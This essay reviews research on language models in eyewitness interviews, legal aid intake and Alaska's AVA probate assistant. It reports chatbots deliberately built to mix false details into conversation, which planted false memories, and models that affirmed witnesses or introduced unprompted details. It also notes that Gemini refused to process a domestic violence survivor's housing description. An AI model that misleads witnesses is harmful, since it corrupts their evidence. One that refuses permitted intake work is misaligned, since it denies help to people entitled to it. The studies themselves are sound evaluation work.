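The most direct evidence on witnesses may come from researchers connected with the University of Portsmouth. In a 2026 article for The Conversation, Milne and May write that AI systems which validate and elaborate on people's accounts can significantly reduce the accuracy of recall and increase errors, compared with systems that passively receive them. The work is ongoing and they give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the comparison is the right one because it varies how the system responds to the witness instead of comparing AI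 with no AI.

### Other instructions and other errors

In a follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), several members of Chan's team varied the honesty of the chatbot. Each of the 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group did nothing further. Two groups read an AI-written summary, either honest or misleading, and two discussed the article with a chatbot that was either honest or mixed false details in with the facts. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the model was GPT-4o and that participants then said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

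People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary also increased false memories, according to the paper's abstract, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. People thus seem more likely to remember false details from a conversation than from reading. The honest chatbot led to fewer false memories than the misleading one, even though both used the same model, so a generated conversation doesn't always cause this many false memories. However, the honest chatbot had the correct facts to work from, and a police interviewer usually doesn't.

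People in this experiment were less confident after talking to the misleading chatbot, whereas in the robbery experiment false memories came with more confidence. This difference may have arisen because the robbery chatbot kept telling people they were right.

Researchers planted the falsehoods in both experiments. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied errors that models make unprompted by having language models summarize videos of traffic accidents. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the summaries left out about half of the central events, and 95% failed to mention that a car had hit a pedestrian. The researchers then showed 331 people a video of such an accident and, a day or two later, gave them an accurate or a misleading summary to read. People who read an accurate summary remembered key details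 correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one. Telling people that an AI had written the summary did not protect them from being misled.

The two halves of this study deal with somewhat different errors. The models' most striking errors were omissions, while the misleading summaries contained false details. A witness will probably notice if a summary leaves out the collision. Even so, the result raises concerns about the common safeguard of asking witnesses to approve a record of their interview. An interviewer could ask only neutral questions and still introduce a false detail by showing the witness a generated record. The witness is supposed to correct the record, but reading it may change her memory first.

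*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of ordinary instructions with mock witnesses, though it is small. Its 28 participants watched a 36-second video of an apparent robbery and wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used the model without special instructions. The other fifteen used it with a prompt, based on an eyewitness protocol, that was meant to make it ask questions like "What color was the vehicle?" rather than "Was the vehicle red?" An hour later, both groups took a 50-question memory test. The average scores were 24.23 with the default model and 24.20 with the guided one.

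The two versions' scores look tied, but with so few participants the study could have missed a real difference of three questions in either direction. There was also no group without GPT-4, so both versions could have helped, or both could have done harm. The transcripts and interviews are more informative than the scores. The default model asked one participant whether an accomplice had acted as a lookout, a new detail it had not been instructed to introduce. Participants noticed when it invented sounds, because the video was silent. They were much less sure about plausible errors, such as the colour of someone's clothes, and tended to blame their own memory.

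The protocol didn't remove the problem of agreement either. One participant in the guided group said the assistant had encouraged them to say something and "didn't say I was wrong after I said it", so they assumed they were right, although it had confirmed nothing. A scripted chatbot that moves on to the next question could leave the same impression, unless users are told at the start that it has no information about what happened and can't tell whether an answer is correct.

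Nobody appears to have repeated the robbery experiment with a model given neutral instructions, but automated questioning can also help witnesses. Dando and Adam (2025) found in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* that witnesses recalled events better in later interviews after a chatbot had taken their first account.

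## Witness interviews that follow a questioning protocol

A questioning protocol sets what kind of question an interviewer asks and when, but unlike a script, it doesn't set the exact wording. Designers can write questions that follow the protocol for software to ask, instruct a language model to follow it, or have a model draft questions for a person to ask. Researchers have tested all three approaches on mock witnesses but have almost never compared them directly.

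### ChatCharlie

Police in England and Wales often take a short first account from a witness at or near the scene, well before the full interview. The College of Policing, their professional body, has a largely prescriptive protocol for these accounts. Dando and Adam based their chatbot, ChatCharlie, on this protocol. It gives the witness ground rules and then asks prepared open and closed questions, which the witness answers by typing.

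Ninety adults watched a one-minute film of two people robbing a corner shop. Within ten minutes, a third of them gave an account to the chatbot ChatCharlie, a third gave one to a human interviewer in person, and a third gave none. The human interviewers also followed a protocol word for word, but unlike the chatbot, they began by building some rapport. The experiment therefore compared two ways of delivering much the same script and did not test a flexible interviewer.

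A week later, one interviewer questioned every witness in person, first asking for free recall and then asking cued questions. The researchers scored the answers against a list of 111 details. They counted an error when a witness got a real detail wrong, such as calling a brown jacket black, and a confabulation when a witness reported something that wasn't in the film.

| First account | Correct details | Errors | Confabulations | Accuracy |
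|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| In person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

Both early accounts clearly helped, and the number of correct details did not differ significantly between them. Recalling an event soon afterwards is known to strengthen memory of it, which may explain most of the gain. Nobody in the experiment simply wrote down what they remembered, so the experiment can't show whether ChatCharlie's questions added to the benefit of recall alone.

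Dando and Adam conclude that witnesses remembered more without making more errors. The comparison with the group that gave no first account supports this well, since the ChatCharlie group recalled almost 50% more with about as many errors. But in the cued part of the later interview, the ChatCharlie group made significantly more errors than the in-person group (p < 0.001), so the conclusion doesn't hold for that comparison. Dando and Adam acknowledge this difference but describe it as small. Over the whole interview, the three groups' errors differed at p = 0.026. Many researchers would call that significant, but Dando and Adam don't, presumably because they tested several outcomes at once.

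However, the in-person group's cued answers contained fewer correct details and more confabulations, so their accuracy was 71%, against 84% for the ChatCharlie group. An investigator might well prefer mistakes about real details, such as the colour of a jacket, to invented details, such as an accomplice who wasn't there.

The paper also says that both early accounts reduced confabulations, but its averages show the opposite. The group with no early account confabulated least and the in-person group most. The accuracy percentages fit the averages, so the mistake is probably in the text.

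### Follow-ups that reuse the witness's words

In *Protecting Victim and Witness Statement*, Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021) tested a chatbot that follows a cognitive-interview script along a mostly fixed path. It asks cued invitations, which are open questions about something the witness has already mentioned. Language-processing software picks out a keyword from the witness's answer and puts it into a template to form a question such as "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike."

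In one study, 127 people watched a video of a man harassing a colleague at work and reported it with one of four tools. The first was a single open question. The second was a questionnaire that added a list of general follow-up questions. The third was a basic chatbot that presented the same follow-ups one at a time. The fourth was a full chatbot that differed from the basic one only in reusing the witness's words in its follow-ups.

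| Tool | Correct items | Extra descriptive items | Incorrect items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Basic chatbot | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot with personal follow-ups | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

The clearest comparison is between the two chatbots. Personal follow-ups doubled the number of extra descriptive items, such as what people looked like, with no sign of more mistakes. They also produced more correct items overall, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the single open question.

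This is good evidence that a scripted system can ask useful follow-ups. The keyword comes from the witness, so the chatbot can't introduce a detail, such as a knife, that the witness hasn't mentioned. But it can pick an unhelpful word or invite a witness to elaborate on her own mistake. The study excluded people who answered the first question with only one sentence, although reticent witnesses most need follow-ups. The company behind Spot, a harassment-reporting chatbot, paid for the study, and one of the researchers co-created Spot. The researchers declared the conflict of interest and registered the study in advance.

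### Children who answered ChatGPT's questions

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, as an interviewer that composed every question. They showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of a man and a child. The video included taking photographs and some physical contact, which could look abusive in another setting. University students with no interview training then questioned 38 of the children over a video call. ChatGPT questioned the other 40, with an assistant typing in each child's answer and reading the next question aloud.

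The students and the model received almost identical instructions to avoid leading questions and to "try to always use open questions". ChatGPT asked 435 questions, of which 274 (63%) were closed and one was open. The students did little better, with 58% closed and 3% open. Sun and colleagues also count directive questions, such as "What did they photograph?", as recommended. On that measure, the two performed about equally, with recommended questions making up an average of 29% of the model's questions and 27% of the students'.

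Children gave fewer false details in the ChatGPT interviews, 2.05 on average against 3.45. However, ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per child and the students asked about 23. Dividing the averages gives

2.05 / 10.9 ≈ 0.19 false details per question for ChatGPT

3.45 / 23.0 ≈ 0.15 false details per question for the students

and the researchers found no significant difference in the rate. ChatGPT drew out less false information because it stopped sooner, and there is no evidence that its questions were safer.

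Although ChatGPT stopped sooner, children gave it 8.5 different correct details and gave the students 7.5, again not a significant difference. Both figures are only about a tenth of the details in the videos, though many of those details were trivial, such as the colour of a chair. Sun and colleagues note that the model often stopped once a child had given some information and could not judge how much more the child might know. In a real investigation, stopping then could be a serious error of omission.

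The study's design limits what it can show. Assignment wasn't truly random, because a child got a human interviewer if a student had booked the same time slot and ChatGPT otherwise. Every child also heard a human voice, and 22 of the 36 children whose answers the researchers counted thought a person had come up with the questions. ChatGPT's questions came about 8.6 seconds after the child stopped talking, compared with 3.5 seconds for the human interviewers' questions, and the researchers suggest that the longer pause may have given children time to think.

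A later pair of experiments, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), examined building rapport with a child separately from asking about the event. In the first experiment, either a language model or a human wrote the rapport-building questions, and every child then answered the same standard questions about what they had seen. Children talked more in response to the model's questions and later recalled the event more accurately, although they liked both kinds of interviewer equally.

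In the second experiment, the rapport questions were standard and the interviewers composed the questions about the event. The model asked fewer questions than trained human interviewers and used fewer of the recommended open prompts. It drew out more correct details per question, but children also made more errors about central details. Such errors, for example about who touched whom, are more serious than errors about the colour of a chair because a case is more likely to depend on them.

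Whether a person or an avatar presented the questions made no significant difference in either experiment. The human voice in the earlier study is therefore less of a concern, at least for cooperative children who have watched something harmless.

HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary from a crime-prevention institute affiliated with the United Nations, concludes that such tools should complement trained professionals. The first experiment suggests one way to divide the work. A model could chat with a child about her pets and school, where a suggestive question does little harm, and a script or a trained person could then ask about the event itself.

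### How much depends on the instructions

GPT-3.5 may have asked so many closed questions because it had poor instructions. Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4 in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*. They had GPT-4 and 60 psychologists write the next question for 100 short excerpts from interviews with children in suspected abuse cases. GPT-4 first worked from the same written guidance as the psychologists. The researchers then rewrote the guidance for the model, cutting the explanations and giving direct examples of good and bad questions.

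| Who wrote the question | Invitations | Directive | Option-posing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.4% | 59.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, same guidance | 10.2% | 47.2% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4, rewritten guidance | 67.8% | 28.4% | 3.7% |

The psychologists had no specific training in investigative interviewing, never saw the rewritten guidance, and couldn't look back at the original while they worked. The result is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4 compares with a good human interviewer. The comparison of GPT-4 under the two sets of guidance is much more convincing. With the original guidance, more than half of the model's questions were already invitations or directive questions. With the rewritten guidance, invitations rose from about a tenth of its questions to two-thirds, and it almost stopped asking option-posing questions.

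The researchers excluded suggestive questions, the most damaging kind, from the count because identifying them often takes more context than the question itself. GPT-4 also sorted the questions into types, with about 85% accuracy when a human expert checked a sample. The types of questions it asked were inconsistent. When it responded to the same excerpt 30 times with the rewritten guidance, typically about 72% of its questions were of its most common type for that excerpt.

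GPT-4 did far worse in live conversation. Järvilehto and colleagues had it interview 16 simulated children in Japanese. Each child avatar could disclose nine relevant details and often replied "I don't know" or changed the subject, as reluctant children do. Only 33% of GPT-4's questions were of a recommended type, compared with 44% for students without training and 71% for professionals who had practised on the avatars and received feedback. GPT-4 obtained 1.6 relevant details per interview, compared with 5.4 for the trained professionals.

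The transcripts show why. When one child avatar said that she loved anime, GPT-4 asked what kind, and the conversation moved on to the penguins in *Madagascar*. When another mentioned Doraemon, a cartoon cat, GPT-4 asked what sort of cats he liked. GPT-4 was picking up the child's own words, roughly as a cued invitation requires, but a trained interviewer would have picked up different words or returned to the day with the father.

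GPT-4 also elicited very few false details, 0.4 per interview, but the researchers attribute this to how little it discussed the suspected abuse. An interviewer can elicit few false details by asking good questions or by barely covering the subject, so the count means little without a measure of how much information the interviewer obtained.

The live test used different instructions from the excerpt test, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers first tried long prompts containing guidelines and protocols, but these made the questions long and complicated, and a short list of rules worked better. No prompt they tried stopped the models from asking "Could you tell me...?", which sounds polite to an adult, but a child may answer just "yes". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and current models would almost certainly follow a rule like "ask one question at a time"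 more reliably. It is harder to guess whether they would keep a reluctant child on the subject without pressing her.

### A strict prompt and 28 witnesses

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 unusually strict instructions for interviewing adult mock witnesses. It had to begin with a set request for free recall and then ask one question per turn. It had to use the witness's own labels, so that "the person in the red jacket" didn't become "the suspect". It was told not to ask yes/no questions about things the witness hadn't mentioned, and it could draft the statement only after the witness typed a particular sentence saying she could recall nothing more.

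The two groups' tied memory scores are only weak evidence that the protocol made no difference. With 28 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly five questions out of 50. The study would probably have missed a reduction of two or three mistakes per witness, which would be enough to make a protocol well worth using.

The positive findings are just as uncertain. People who used ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly, scoring him 8.2 against 10.0 on what appears to be a scale from 3 to 21 (p = 0.043). This was one of four opinion measures. If the prompt made no difference to any of them and they were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

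In the guided group, witnesses who felt they had a clear picture of the event tended to score better on the memory test, with a correlation of 0.55. If this link were reliable, police could give more weight to witnesses who felt sure. With 15 people, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.83. Dando and Adam found that their witnesses' confidence did not predict accuracy.

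Zhou and colleagues also let participants use the assistant however they liked, and some used it only to tidy the language of statements they had written alone. The researchers don't report how often GPT-4 broke its instructions, so if the results were poor, readers couldn't tell whether the protocol was at fault or GPT-4 hadn't followed it.

### Ways to enforce a protocol

Of these methods, only fixed text lets a reviewer know in advance which details the interviewer can introduce. Minhas and colleagues' template, "You referred to ___", addresses much of the usual objection that fixed text can't follow up on what a witness says. The template works for any witness, and the only word not approved in advance is the one the witness supplies.

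Instructions only make good questions more likely. Suppose a model avoids suggestion in 98% of its questions, which would be a very good record. If its lapses are independent, the chance that a 25-question interview contains at least one suggestive question is

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

A single lapse can contaminate the rest of a child's account, though it may not matter in a customer survey. Software could check each question before showing it. Järvilehto and colleagues used a simple list of opening words, such as "Did" and "Could", to catch option-posing questions that GPT-4 had put in the wrong category, and the same list could block such questions. The list would not catch "When did he lock the door?" put to a child who had never mentioned a door. To catch that question, the software would have to compare it with everything the child had said.

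A human who reads out the model's questions could in principle make that comparison. The assistant in Sun and colleagues' study didn't, because their job was to read out the questions as the model produced them. For real interviews, the researchers propose that a model should suggest questions on a tablet, on a screen behind the child or through augmented-reality glasses, and that the interviewer should be free to reject them. This keeps a person responsible for every question. But the interviewer has to spot a bad question within seconds while listening to a child, and the researchers say that professionals depart from good practice partly because they find it hard to tell question types apart. None of these studies tested an interviewer who could reject the model's questions.

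Non-suggestive questioning doesn't need a complete script, but it does need a guarantee about where the details in each question come from, which a prompt alone can't provide. The safest use of a language model in a witness interview is probably to choose which of the witness's own words go into an approved sentence. If it chooses badly, a child witness talks briefly about something irrelevant, such as a cartoon cat, and a person or a rule has to redirect the interview.

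## Legal aid intake that combines fixed rules with a language model

Intake is the interview in which a legal aid office decides whether to help someone for free. Glover (2025) reports in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* that offices that get money from the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which funds civil legal aid in the United States, turn away at least half of the requests they receive. An intake interview has to collect an account, as a witness interview does, but it also has to compare that account with the office's rules, so a language model can go wrong in its judgement as well as in its questions.

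### Why eligibility rules are hard to write as branches

In *Getting in the Door*, Quinten Steenhuis and Hannes Westermann separate formal requirements, such as income and citizenship, from substantive ones about the applicant's legal problem. Formal requirements suit a branching script, because a household's income is either under the limit or not.

Substantive requirements are much harder to check with a form. One Missouri office takes cases in which the tenant has "good claims" against the landlord, but a tenant would need a lawyer to tell her whether her claims are good. Terms like this are open-textured, meaning no list of facts settles in advance which cases they cover. A designer could include questions about broken heating, leaks and complaints to the landlord, but would probably leave out some good claims.

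The rules also change as grants start and end, sometimes from week to week, and they differ between offices. Of the four Missouri programs that Steenhuis and Westermann worked with, only one singled out security deposit disputes, two gave priority to discrimination, and one took every landlord–tenant dispute.

Australian rules have similar features. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) describes the tests at Legal Aid NSW, the agency for New South Wales. The agency may refuse an applicant because of her lifestyle and general spending, even if she passes the income and assets tests. Another test is whether the agency has money left, so an application that passes one month could fail the next.

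Human staff struggle with such rules too. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* describes internal guides that run up to seven pages, with 30 or more rules, and says the people who use them make inconsistent decisions.

### How Missouri Tenant Help works

Missouri Tenant Help is a website for renters with an intake tool that Steenhuis and Westermann's team built in docassemble. Callers on hold for legal aid hear a message about it. The tool takes about five minutes and has fixed and generated stages.

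| Stage | What happens | Fixed or generated |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The tool asks about citizenship, income and location | Fixed questions and rules |
| Account | The tenant describes her problem in her own words | Fixed request, free answer |
| Comparison | A language model reads her account and the local office's rules | Generated judgement, staff-written rules |
| Follow-up | The model asks up to ten questions if it needs more facts | Generated |
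| Result | The tenant learns whether she probably qualifies | The model decides, with a fixed disclaimer and contact details |

At the comparison stage, the model must return one of three results: the tenant qualifies, she doesn't, or more information is needed. The designers set its temperature to zero to make its answers more consistent. They gave it each office's rules as plain text, exactly as staff had written them, so when a grant ends, someone can update the rules by replacing a paragraph instead of redrawing a decision tree.

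In the Stanford Legal Design Lab's example, a tenant writes "I got kicked out of my house", and the model generates a question about whether her landlord gave formal notice or went to court before evicting her. The answer helps distinguish a court eviction from a lockout. The question assumes that a landlord put her out, which is a reasonable guess on a website for renters.

An early version of the tool also advised tenants to work things out with their landlords, which is outside the role of an intake tool. The designers fixed this by telling the model that its only task was to check the minimum criteria. They left sample replies out of its instructions because including them had led the model to make things up.

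### The 2024 evaluation

Steenhuis and Westermann tested eight models on 16 descriptions of housing problems. They generated the descriptions with ChatGPT, reworded them, and decided what the correct first response would be under the rules of three offices. This gave 48 cases per model. GPT-4-turbo did best. Its published scores imply these counts:

| Correct response | Model accepted | Model rejected | Model asked a question | Total |
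|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 16 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Reject | 2 | 19 | 4 | 25 |
| Ask a question | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 20 | 9 | 48 |

GPT-4-turbo made one wrongful rejection (telling someone who qualifies that she doesn't) and three wrongful acceptances (sending someone on to the office when she doesn't qualify, or when the software should have asked her more first).

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the model's acceptances, say, that were correct. Recall is the share of the cases it should have accepted that it did accept. Then

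F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is low if either one is low.

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 16/19 = 0.84 | 16/18 = 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Reject | 19/20 = 0.95 | 19/25 = 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Ask a question | 4/9 = 0.44 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.57 |

Weighting each F1 score by the number of cases gives

(18 × 0.86 + 25 × 0.84 + 5 × 0.57) / 48 ≈ 0.82

The other models scored between 0.56 and 0.69. Steenhuis and Westermann had refined their instructions on GPT-4-turbo, which probably explains much of its lead.

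F1 is a poor guide to which model is safest, because it treats a wrongful rejection as no worse than a wrongful acceptance. Llama 3.1 405B accepted all 18 eligible cases and wrongly rejected nobody, yet it scored only 0.59 because it correctly rejected just 8 of the 25 ineligible cases. Across all eight models there were 3 wrongful rejections, 49 wrongful acceptances and 83 needless questions. Six models never wrongly rejected anyone, but they also failed to reject more than half of the cases they should have, which limits how much work they could save staff.

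The answer key also contained an error. In one case, a landlord had threatened to evict a tenant over a support animal, and the two experts running the test had marked rejection as the correct response. GPT-4-turbo asked which city she lived in and whether the landlord had filed for eviction. This led the experts to notice that in Kansas City the risk of eviction was enough to qualify, so their own answer was a wrongful rejection.

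A managing attorney also reviewed 11 complete conversations in which a researcher played a tenant who revealed facts gradually. The attorney judged the result correct in eight, but seven lacked follow-up questions that would have helped. For example, the model didn't treat a flimsy door or lock as a potentially serious problem. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to take the case, more than the tool was meant to collect.

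Google's Gemini refused to process one description from a domestic violence survivor whose landlord wouldn't renew her lease. An intake tool that can't handle mentions of violence won't work for some of the people who most need a lawyer.

### Why a wrongful rejection is worse

If the system wrongly accepts an applicant, she waits on hold before an intake worker catches the mistake, which wastes time for both of them. If it wrongly rejects her, she may never call, and may face an eviction hearing without the lawyer she could have had.

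Suppose a wrongful rejection does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful acceptance, and the applicant has a probability *p* of being eligible. Rejecting her has an expected harm of *pk*, and accepting her has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The software should therefore reject her only if

p < 1 / (k + 1)

GPT-4-turbo rejected 20 cases, one of them wrongly, so its rejections were worthwhile only if *k* was below 19. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) puts a human intake interview at 20 to 30 minutes, so 19 needless interviews would take six to ten hours. Losing a home that a lawyer could have saved seems clearly worse. The hours still matter, because an office that turns away half its applicants could spend them on someone else.

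Missouri Tenant Help reduces the harm by presenting its answer as a prediction and giving the office's phone number, so a tenant who is told "probably not" can still call. But if she expects to wait for hours, she may well take that answer as final.

The office is unlikely to notice wrongful rejections, because its staff meet the people the software wrongly accepts but not those who gave up. Offices rarely publish their rules, so applicants have no reason to suspect a mistake. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a similar problem with a tool that screens criminal records. Clients never use the tool themselves, and its errors affect them months later, when the errors are nearly impossible to trace. An office could look for wrongful rejections by phoning a random sample of the people its software had discouraged.

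One of the student teams in Hagan and Al Haider's report built a telephone intake system and removed its ability to reject callers. The system now sets a tentative flag, which a person reviews. This also addressed a problem seen in testing, where callers who sensed that a rejection was coming gave false answers in order to qualify. The team also concluded that turning away an eligible caller should count as an outright failure rather than be averaged with scores for things like voice quality. An F1 score does a similar kind of averaging.

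### Later tests and deployments

The models from 2024 are now several generations old, and newer ones are much better at the related task of sorting legal problems. Steenhuis (2025), in *That's So FETCH*, tested this sorting on 419 real requests, including their spelling mistakes, to the Oregon State Bar's lawyer referral service. The software could suggest two categories, and got half credit if it found only the right broad area of law. GPT-5 scored 96.7%, GPT-4.1-mini 81.4%, and simple keyword matching 54.2%. A combination of three cheap models, keywords and an older classifier scored 97.4%, only about three requests better than GPT-5.

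Those scores suggest that the first step, identifying an applicant's problem, has become fairly easy. But they don't measure eligibility, and most of the requests were labeled only with one of 15 broad areas. When the Oregon system's classification is uncertain, an ordinary form shows the applicant up to three generated questions. Applicants the system screens out can still call a person.

The closest thing to a repeat of the Missouri test used a prototype that Stanford students built with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in California. The prototype also begins with fixed questions and then lets a model follow up on the applicant's story. On 16 invented cases, it agreed with human experts on eligibility about 90% of the time and turned away nobody who was eligible. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if all 16 applicants had been eligible, a system that wrongly rejects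 one in six would have a 5% chance of rejecting none of them.

The prototype also made errors in what it asked and recorded. It asked one applicant whether she had a court date after she had already given the date, and its summary of another case covered the eviction but left out the possible claim over mould. Early versions failed to ask whether the tenant had received court papers.

Tests on invented cases can also miss serious faults. Hagan and Al Haider report that the telephone team tested its system on simulated callers and then on volunteers. The legal aid office's paralegals then tried it and found a premature rejection, a misrouted case and a broken Spanish version that the earlier tests had missed. As of summer 2026, none of the class's five tools was ready for the public.

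Another team's chatbot interviewed disabled tenants and drafted letters to their landlords. In a long conversation, it could lose an early request, such as permission for a support animal, and still produce a polished letter. The team addressed this by storing each fact in a structured record as the tenant gave it and generating the letter from that record. Fixed slots suit this task because a blank field is easier to notice than a sentence missing from a letter.

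Mid-Missouri Legal Services, on whose rules GPT-4-turbo had performed worst (an F1 score of 0.69), has since introduced its own AI intake. Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way* describes a cautious launch with a few community partners. Applicants type their problem, the system classifies it, and they can correct the result. According to Citizen Portal's *Mid Missouri Legal Services uses AI to classify online intake* (2026), an AI-written summary of a panel discussion, the office tells applicants that the AI is optional and won't affect eligibility decisions. If that is right, the office uses the model for classification, which it does best, and not for eligibility, where mistakes are hardest to detect.

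No office appears to have published a count of wrongful rejections among real applicants.

### The case for a templated form

Many offices could do intake without a language model. A lawyer can check a branching form line by line. Two of the five teams in Hagan and Al Haider's report chose not to use a language model for their core logic, and one of them built its criminal records tool around a decision tree that encodes Oklahoma's statutes. This design also keeps most client data away from outside AI companies.

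Simple forms can save a lot of time. LSC's *Online Intake & Triage (Replicable TIG Projects)* reports that users of a Michigan system finished its questions in 107 seconds on average, and that online applications saved an Ohio office 10 to 15 minutes of staff time per accepted case. In Massachusetts, Community Legal Aid accepted 35% of the applications that came through a basic web form and 53% after it switched to a guided interview. The new interview probably screened out more people who didn't qualify, but the acceptance rate would also rise if it wrongly discouraged borderline applicants.

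Missouri Tenant Help's language model costs about five cents per use, far less than a minute of a paralegal's time. Keeping a decision tree up to date may well cost more than running the model, at least where the rules change often, so cost is a fairly weak argument for using fixed rules alone.

A form treats identical answers identically, but a language model may not, because spelling, dialect and tone can also affect its output. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tests models on yes/no questions about law and government benefits, including questions where the prompt contains everything needed to decide eligibility. A lawyer who saw the San Bernardino prototype raised the same worry about less articulate clients. However, people may still understand the same question differently, as Schober and Conrad's respondents did with a question about furniture.

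### The case against a templated form

Fazio (2019), in *Help-Seeker Intake Tool Interim Evaluation*, describes a fully templated form at Justice Connect, an Australian legal charity where she led the innovation team. The form cut staff time on the phone by 22 to 44% in most of the charity's programs, and staff thought decisions had become more consistent. But applicants had trouble picking their legal problem from a long list, and many struggled with the questions on income and assets.

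People seeking legal help can find it hard to choose the right category. Steenhuis gives the example of someone who can't get disability benefits and has to work out that the problem falls under "Administrative Law". He also cites research in which only 29% of people with a legal problem recognised it as legal.

Many people also leave the form before the end. Over three months, 1,835 people opened the first page of Justice Connect's form and 933 reached a recommended service. Of the 163 who began the questions for its homelessness program, 19 applied. These figures overstate abandonment because the form screens out people who don't qualify, and Fazio's data don't separate them from those who gave up. LSC (2019) published similar figures from a project in Maine and Connecticut, where about 24 people a month completed an online form, compared with more than 500 intakes overall. The project's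 staff took this as a sign that the screening worked.

A low application rate may be a sign that screening questions are wrongly rejecting people. When Justice Connect's program for non-profit organisations first put its questions online, 10.7% of those who started went on to apply. The charity thought this was low and removed some screening questions, and the share rose to about 17%. After the change, 44% of applicants became clients. If the additional applicants became clients at about the same rate as the others, the original questions had been turning away people the charity would have helped, even though staff had approved every word of the form.

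Scripts can also have ordinary bugs. Community Legal Aid's *TIG 15028 CLA Final Report* (2019) mentions that some applicants were able to submit incomplete applications, for reasons staff were still trying to understand.

The two hardest parts of Justice Connect's form were legal categories and income. Fazio suggested looking into software that could interpret an applicant's own description to help with the legal categories. She also suggested letting casual workers enter their income as an average or a range, which doesn't require a language model.

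## Legal help assistants that retrieve approved text

People who describe a legal problem at intake usually also want to know what to do about it. A language model that answers from its training may give them another state's law or a deadline that doesn't exist, so some courts and legal charities make the software look up approved text first. A retrieval-only assistant displays that text, while an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation writes a new answer from it.

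Retrieval ensures that the documents are real and, if staff have vetted them, sound. But the software may still find the wrong document, or the model may give an answer that doesn't agree with the right one. The model may drop a condition or draw a conclusion that the text doesn't support. It may also add something from its training, because telling it to use only the supplied text doesn't erase what else it has learned.

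### AVA, Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions on the state court system's website about probate, the process in which a court authorizes someone to distribute a dead person's property. The court built AVA with LawDroid, a legal technology company, using a grant from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). They expected the project to take three months. According to the State Justice Institute's *NCSC's National Leadership on AI in the Courts Draws Major Media Attention*, the NCSC's Aubrie Souza told NBC News that it had taken well over a year and three months because of the checking needed to get it right.

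Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, describes AVA in February 2025, when the team was comparing models from OpenAI and Anthropic for accuracy and tone. Testing had found inaccurate inferences and inconsistent replies, and the team was working hard to keep outside sources out of the answers. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar about the project, also mentions cases where the chatbot inferred incorrect legal principles. Better search would not necessarily fix such errors, since a model can make them even when given the right text.

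The team responded by narrowing AVA's sources and its job. They turned the court's self-help material into question-and-answer pairs, which they vetted before adding. AVA covers only Alaska probate. In its FAQ, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the Alaska Court System says that AVA can't review documents, predict the result of a case or tell people what to do in it. Each answer links to the court webpages it relied on, and the court asks users to check the answer against them. According to Cyberjustice Laboratory, AVA also asks clarifying questions, which language models often fail to do unprompted.

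The rule against telling people what to do is awkward because many of them ask what to do. Four of the 16 questions in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), which the team used for testing, are of this kind. "I'm the personal representative. What do I have to do?" comes from the person in charge of the estate, and a general list of duties would answer it. But someone who suspects that her brother pressured their mother into signing a will, and asks what she can do about it, probably wants advice. If AVA lists her options without recommending one, she may still take the first as a recommendation.

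The *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* reports that the team put 91 questions to AVA, recorded each answer, and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then refined the answers. After several rounds, the team cut the list to about 15 questions for continued quality control.

The longer list from Court Leader is realistic. One person wants to lease out a dead relative's fishing permit, another asks AVA to represent them, and a third writes only "My husband hits me." The short list has no question about violence, so checks using only that list could miss a change that made AVA respond badly to a person in danger.

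Even a perfect score on all 91 questions would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the team had refined AVA on those same questions. A better test would use new questions from real users. The court keeps transcripts, and according to its FAQ, outside organizations may audit the answers and publish a report. The court released AVA in January 2026 and offers it on its website, but no audit or error rate appears to have been published yet.

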